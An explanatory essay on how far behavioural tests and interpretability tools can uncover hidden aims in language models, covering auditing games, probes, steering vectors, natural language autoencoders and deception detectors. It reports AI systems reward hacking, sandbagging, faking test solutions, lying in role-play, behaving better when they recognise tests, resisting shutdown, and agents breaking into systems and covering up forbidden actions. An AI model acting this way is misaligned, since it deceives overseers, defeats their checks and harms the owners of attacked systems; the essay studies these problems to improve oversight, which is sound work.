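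A frightening story can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Suppose a model is told to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut down halfway through. If it sometimes carries on, a researcher may report that it resists being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to choose. If it wavered just as often, the shutdown result would be weak evidence of a desire to survive. They also compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to harm people on stage is a poor guide to what he will do at home.

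These objections concern what a model's behaviour is evidence of, so they apply to good behaviour as well. If a model plays whatever role a prompt suggests, its kind behaviour in a test where it plays a kind assistant is weak evidence of how it would behave in other roles.

The Hugging Face attack avoids some of these problems. Nobody wrote a story for the agents in which breaking in was the obvious move, and their instructions allowed only one specified route. Hundreds of agents took part, so the evidence is more than an anecdote. But the investigators lacked a comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR's transcripts covered mainly the roughly 1,200 that used the message board. Those agents received requests from one another, and a researcher told METR that they had been trained to collaborate in some situations, so they may have been following requests rather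 than pursuing a shared aim. To find out, investigators would need to see what agents with impossible tasks did when they received no messages.

### How an AI system differs from a car

Developers can run comparisons like this far more easily than a car buyer could. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), points out that they can try a text-based system on a huge range of prompts, quickly and perhaps cheaply. When they find bad behaviour, they can look for its cause by varying the prompt. They can also start each test from a fresh copy, whereas a car wears slightly with every trip.

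Carlsmith adds that we mostly judge people by their behaviour too. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had one. He thinks we may come to trust a roughly human-level AI system with dangerous options more than we would trust a human, because we will have tested it much more thoroughly. But we also have long experience of other people and some insight into their minds from our own, and we have much less of either with a new kind of AI system.

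Even a huge number of tests covers only a tiny share of what users might type. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words. Most are gibberish, and a system may treat many of the rest alike, but testers need a reason to think it does. By the rule of three, a million tests without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about three per million. That would still allow 3,000 failures in a billion uses, even if every use were like the tests.

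Carlsmith thinks the hardest problem is that developers can't safely test the cases that matter most. To see directly whether a system would seize control of important infrastructure, they would have to give it a real chance to do so, and they might not be able to undo the result. They can build a harmless imitation, but the system may recognise it. Some conditions don't exist yet, such as a world in which somebody has cured cancer. A scheming system would also try to behave just as a safe one does, whereas a worn timing belt doesn't adapt to the buyer's route. Carlsmith concludes that if the system is good enough at this, it will be hard to identify by studying its behaviour.

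These are reasons to look inside, but AI systems are harder to inspect than cars. A mechanic knows what a timing belt is for because engineers designed it and documented its purpose, whereas nobody chose a language model's individual weights or wrote a manual for them. Carlsmith worries that researchers may never understand such systems fully enough to be confident they haven't missed something important, and that very capable systems may think with concepts humans can't grasp.

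But inspecting an AI system is easier in one respect. Researchers with full access can record every number a model computes, and can take a copy apart without affecting the original. So they can avoid Costello's problem of using up a match by checking that it would light. They mainly lack the mechanic's knowledge of what the parts do. Economists often lacked similar knowledge when they asked how managers' pricing rules affect a whole market.

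### What if an aim is only a pattern of behaviour?

Some researchers would object that there is no hidden aim to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes two approaches to attributing aims. On the behavioural approach, we can attribute an aim to a system if doing so helps to explain and predict what it does. On the mechanistic approach, an aim is a distinct state inside the model that researchers can measure. Someone who takes the behavioural approach may think that evidence from inside the model is irrelevant, as Gul and Pesendorfer thought about preferences.

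But a pattern of behaviour includes what a system would do in situations that nobody has tried. We might say that "fragile" means only that a glass would break if dropped. We can still learn that a glass is fragile without dropping it, by finding a crack, because the crack is evidence that the glass would break even though it isn't part of what "fragile" means.

Suppose a system answers questions about medicines, and doctors have checked 10,000 of its answers and found them all correct. It may give whatever answer the evidence best supports, or whatever answer a doctor would accept. With either aim, it would give the same answers as long as the doctors are right, but different answers when it knows of a new side effect that doctors don't believe in yet. On the behavioural approach, the difference between the two aims consists in how the system would answer in such cases, and the 10,000 answers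 don't show which aim it has. If researchers could find out whether its answers depend on an internal estimate of the truth or of a doctor's reaction, they would learn something about how it would answer in cases nobody has checked.

So the behavioural approach doesn't undermine Hausman's argument, just as Friedman's interest in prediction didn't. It rules out evidence from inside a system only for someone who already knows everything the system would do. The argument also doesn't require a system to have one stable aim. If a model is more like an actor with many roles, developers need to know which role it will play in which situation, and its internals may help them find out. Carlsmith argues that a system needs to be safe only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. Developers could stop using the word "aim" and still want any evidence that would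 help them predict what the system will do in those dangerous situations.

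## What has inspecting AI internals revealed that behaviour did not?

Researchers can test what inspection adds by planting a bad aim or habit in a model and asking others to find it. Since they know what they planted, they can compare auditors who only talk to the model with auditors who also look inside. Researchers have also inspected models built for ordinary use, where the findings matter more but there is no known answer to check them against.

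### How do researchers read a model's internals?

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. The model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but its activations depend on what it is reading or writing. Anyone with full access to the model can record the activations, but as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, decoding them is hard. The field that tries to decode them is called *interpretability*.

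A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from two known kinds of text, such as true and false statements. They look for a weighted sum of the numbers in each activation that is high for one kind and low for the other. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and true statements gave (1, 4) and (2, 5) while false ones gave (4, 1) and (5, 2). The first number minus the second is −3 for the true statements and 3 for the false ones, so the probe could flag anything above zero as false. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which makes it easier to find a sum that works on the examples but harder to know what it measures. Neel Nanda, who studies model internals at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

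Researchers can also change a model's activations while it is running. For example, they might compute a *steering vector*, the average difference between the model's activations on honest and dishonest answers. Adding this vector to the activations should make the model more honest, and subtracting it should make the model less honest.

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need examples that somebody has sorted in advance. It is a separate program that learns to rebuild each activation h as a sum of patterns from a long list:

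h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a *feature*, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Nearly all the f's are zero for any one activation. Someone has to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts in which it is strongest. Newer tools skip this step by training a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

### An auditing game

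In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim, and teams that don't know the aim try to find it. In a well-known example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to aim for *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in ways the scoring's designers didn't intend. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

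Some of the techniques from this game use only text, so the score of three out of four doesn't show that success depended on inspecting the model's internals. In one technique, an auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide information in its replies may still reveal it when writing as the user. In another, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text.

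Access to training data makes the result even harder to interpret. An auditor who can search the texts a model learned from may find its hidden aim there, without testing the model or reading its activations. This is more like reading a car's repair records than opening the hood. To find out how much internals help, researchers therefore have to withhold the training data from auditors.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this with the same model, using AI agents as auditors. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations were better at finding the cause of its bad behaviour than the comparison agents. They could succeed without the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contrast with earlier work. So the data aren't essential for finding this aim, although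 the result doesn't show that better questions would have failed to find it.

In a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, some models *sandbagged*, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors limited to the models' inputs and outputs couldn't identify which ones were sandbagging.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent do the auditing. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and the agent audited each model many times. For example, one model subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

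They planted each behaviour in some models by training them on conversations in which an assistant showed it, and in others by training them on 40,000 documents about fictional tests that had found the behaviour in the model. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trained a model to imitate answers from which another model had removed any confession. The tougher one also penalised it for the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

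The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write 25,000 tokens during an investigation and then had ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With only a chat window, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding one of five tools that read or alter internals changed this as follows, on average:

| How the behaviour got in | Training against confession | Effect of adding a tool that uses internals |
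|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than one percentage point either way |
| Documents | Tougher | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Tougher | 3.8 points worse |

The three best tools didn't use internals. In these, a helper model wrote and ran many different prompts, then gave the auditor the results. Some prompts forced the audited model to begin its answer with particular words, and others used the two tricks from the auditing game. Overall success with these tools ranged from 51.6% to 58%. The model's responses to these prompts are still behavioural evidence, although an ordinary chatbot user couldn't run all of them. On the hardest models, those in the last row of the table, no tool improved on the chat window by more than 2.1 points.

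Extra evidence could make the agent a worse auditor without contradicting Good's theorem, because using a tool left less time for asking questions, and the agent sometimes trusted the wrong tool. When the researchers used a steering vector to make models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate with this tool was only 22.3%.

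Some individual cases are more encouraging. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the agent with a chat window discovered this in only one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government and started asking about policy. With a tool that describes activations in words, it succeeded in 14. So internals revealed something that ordinary questions usually missed. But the agent also succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that generate many prompts, so better questions would have revealed it too.

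No tool that used internals helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write many user messages, some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of testing how the model treated people from different companies. It then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tools that read activations had used 50 general-purpose prompts, and activations reflect only the text the model is processing. If none of those prompts mentioned Anthropic, the flattery may have left little to find. A mechanic can see a worn brake pad while the car is parked, but someone reading activations must first put the model in a revealing situation, as must someone testing behaviour.

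The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by copying the expected test answers into the code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use this kind of evidence better.

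Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew it was looking for one. The results therefore show how often an auditor finds a fault that exists, but not how often it would report a fault in a sound model, and a likelihood ratio requires both rates. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planting a single behaviour may leave traces that are unusually easy to read, so a bad aim that developed gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find.

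### Making a model less aware of tests

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how researchers used internals to change the result of a safety test on a model that Anthropic was about to release. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. But this model was also much better than earlier ones at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

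This is like disabling the software that detected when a Volkswagen was in a laboratory, and then measuring the car's exhaust in the same laboratory. The result still describes behaviour, but the testers needed access to the internals to get it. Ordinary tests could not have replaced this, however many were run, because even a long clean record would have applied only to a model as suspicious of being tested as this one was during those tests.

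Nanda, Engels and colleagues conclude that the original tests had measured evaluation awareness and not alignment. That seems a little too strong, because the altered model still behaved well in about 92% of cases. The true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%, since subtracting the vector only partly removed the model's awareness. It could also be lower, because a steering vector may have other effects, as when the models in AuditBench confessed to faults they didn't have. Subtracting a random vector of the same size is one way to check. If the model misbehaves just as often, the change isn't due to reduced awareness of being tested.

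### Putting activations into words

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness with a different tool, the *natural language autoencoder* that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. It consists of two language models. The first receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt version ĥ close to the original, and the researchers measure success by the share of variation explained:

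1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the description did no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means a perfect copy. Scores were 0.3 to 0.4 after the models had practised on summaries that another Claude model wrote, and later reached 0.6 to 0.8, which still left 20% to 40% of the variation missing.

A description can score well without being true or even readable, since the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the descriptions were connected to what Opus 4.6 did next. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned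 both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model dropped "rabbit" as its ending, and the most common replacements were "mouse" and "house".

The tool has also helped explain a breakdown, one of the two situations in which Hausman thought inspection most useful. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another foreign language, and its behaviour didn't show why. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

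The same audit found cases in which the model seemed to believe that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Because nobody can check directly what the model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the tool's results changed as they should. Signs of evaluation awareness were more common on tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers rewrote a test to be more realistic. According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the tool found signs of this awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. An audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found unspoken reasoning about how the model's work would be graded. METR could learn of a similar concern only from what the Hugging Face attackers wrote, whereas this tool can detect it when a model writes nothing.

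However, the descriptions often contain false details. If a text is about a historical dynasty, the description may name a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. They could check this by comparing the descriptions with the text. There is no equally simple check for a claim about the model's goals, so a user has to assume that the tool is about as accurate on goals as it is on details of the text, or confirm its claims in some other way.

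### Can anyone test a lie detector for AI?

A developer might prefer an alarm that goes off whenever a model deceives someone. A probe could serve as one, and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues worked on this in 2025. How good such an alarm is depends on the share of deceptive answers it catches and the share of honest answers it flags by mistake.

Both numbers matter because serious deception is presumably rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and flags 1% of honest ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90, ten times the good mechanic's. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers will include 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches 90 of them and also flags 9,999 honest answers, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Running a second, equally accurate check with independent mistakes on the flagged answers would leave 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms,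 few enough for people to read.

To estimate these rates, researchers need examples that they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough examples of the right kind. The dangerous kind of deception is *strategic*, meaning that a system says something because of what it will lead somebody to believe. A poker player's bluff is strategic, unlike a stick insect's camouflage. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. To tell the difference, we could see whether it stops once its owner is obviously sceptical.

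Researchers often get a model to lie by putting it in a story, but the story alone doesn't show what kind of deception this is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a story in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. Alpha receives an illegal tip that it can trade on, and its boss later asks whether it had inside information. If Alpha denies this, the model may be deceiving its boss or playing a character who does.

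In another test, the model plays a secret agent who must tell the president whether documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and surging adrenaline. When Smith and colleagues asked who had probably written prompts like this, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. It almost always dropped the character when they sent a follow-up message telling it to stop role-playing.

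Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a lie detector would have been right not to flag it. But a researcher who had labelled the statement a lie would count that as an error by the detector.

One solution is to use only cases in which the model's written reasoning shows that it intends to deceive. This usually gives reliable labels, but in those cases we can already find the intention by reading the reasoning. A detector is useful when it adds something to what the model has written, and we have no labels for those cases. A probe that had only learned to respond to words about deception would pass a test on written plans but miss an unwritten one.

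Smith and colleagues note that much of this applies to behavioural methods as well, such as asking a model whether it just lied. Machine learning systems have also often handled situations harder than their training examples, so a probe trained on simple lies may well catch complicated ones. But researchers still need a few certain cases of strategic deception to test whether it does. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the prompt to alter what a model believes and watching how its answers change, as with the dog and the sceptical owner. Researchers therefore need careful behavioural experiments to check a tool meant to make up for weak behavioural evidence.

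Tools that read internals can also find things that aren't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. This happened because they made many comparisons without correcting for the number. If a researcher checks 10,000 features, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking related to deception by luck, about ten will. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. A random network has learned no aims, so if a method gives equally convincing accounts of a random network and a trained one, those accounts have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence that the trained one has aims. Researchers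 can compare a method's results on random and trained networks without knowing what aims the trained one has.

### Nanda's case against relying on internals

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he no longer believes that interpretability might be the only way to make powerful AI systems reliably safe. His earlier reasoning was close to Hausman's, in that he thought developers needed to read a system's thoughts because a clever enough system could say whatever they hoped to hear but should find it much harder to fake its thoughts. He now calls this argument an "isolated demand for rigor", because it requires near certainty from behavioural tests without establishing whether reading internals could provide it.

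Nanda thinks inspecting a model's internals can't provide high reliability, at least with methods that people are likely to develop without a breakthrough. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect behavioural methods to achieve that against a superintelligent system either. Even the best tools for inspecting internals make errors, as the variation missing from the rebuilt activations shows. Models also seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, the units whose outputs make up an activation, so one neuron may do several unrelated jobs. Researchers call this *superposition*. Nanda's objection applies even if a model never tries to hide anything, and detectors can also be made to fail.

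Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Likelihood ratios show when this is true. Suppose a search of a model's internals finds a bad aim 30% of the time when there is one, and never reports one that isn't there. If the chance of a bad aim was 20% before the search, finding one raises it to 100%, while finding nothing lowers it only to about 15%. Finding nothing would mean much more if the search caught 99% of bad aims, but researchers would have to know that it did, which is the problem Smith and colleagues describe.

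Readers of Nanda's post argued about how much of a model researchers would need to understand. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of it, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts they cover.

That was in 2025, and some researchers have since become more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people had misread the evidence for superposition. An early image-recognition network had a famous neuron that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy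 to interpret. Cammarata thinks most neurons in even the largest language models are now understandable, but calls this a working hypothesis.

If he is right, one of Nanda's reasons for pessimism is much weaker. But researchers also need a theory of how the parts combine, because they could know what each neuron responds to without knowing what billions of weights will do together. Vernon Smith knew exactly what each of his traders would pay, but the outcome still depended on the rules they traded under.

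Nanda wants developers to keep inspecting internals as one of several imperfect methods that fail for different reasons. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of models with bad aims, and a tool that reads internals misses 50%. If their failures are unrelated, only 10% of those models will get past both. If the tool catches only models that the tests catch anyway, 20% will still get past. So a tool that misses more models than the tests do can still be worth having, if it catches some that they miss. In AuditBench, two of the tools that used internals each beat the chat window on eight of the 14 behaviours.

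He also points out that behavioural methods can improve. Developers can question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies, or edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that it isn't being tested. Editing the reasoning is meant to produce the same result as the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5, but doesn't require access to activations. Nanda thinks that reading a model's reasoning is probably a better first step than reading its internals.

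### What Anthropic's researchers now expect of their tools

The value of that first step depends on how much of its thinking a model writes down. Lindsey warned in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that models may be writing down less of it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, behavioural evidence will get weaker, and inspecting internals will matter more even if the tools for it don't improve.

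Lindsey's team used to aim mainly for a complete, part-by-part account of how a model works, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. Lindsey is more optimistic about turning activations into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use. But his team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence, and some of the newest are still at an early stage. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved method for reading out the concepts a model is using in *Circuits Updates*, where readers are asked to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments.

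Lindsey also wants to use the tools after something has gone wrong, as when AI systems have attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then need to know what the model was thinking or what in its situation prompted its behaviour. The tools' unreliability matters less here than it does for a monitor that has to stop a harmful action within seconds. Investigators have time to treat a description as a lead and confirm it by other means, as they did when they found the badly translated training data.
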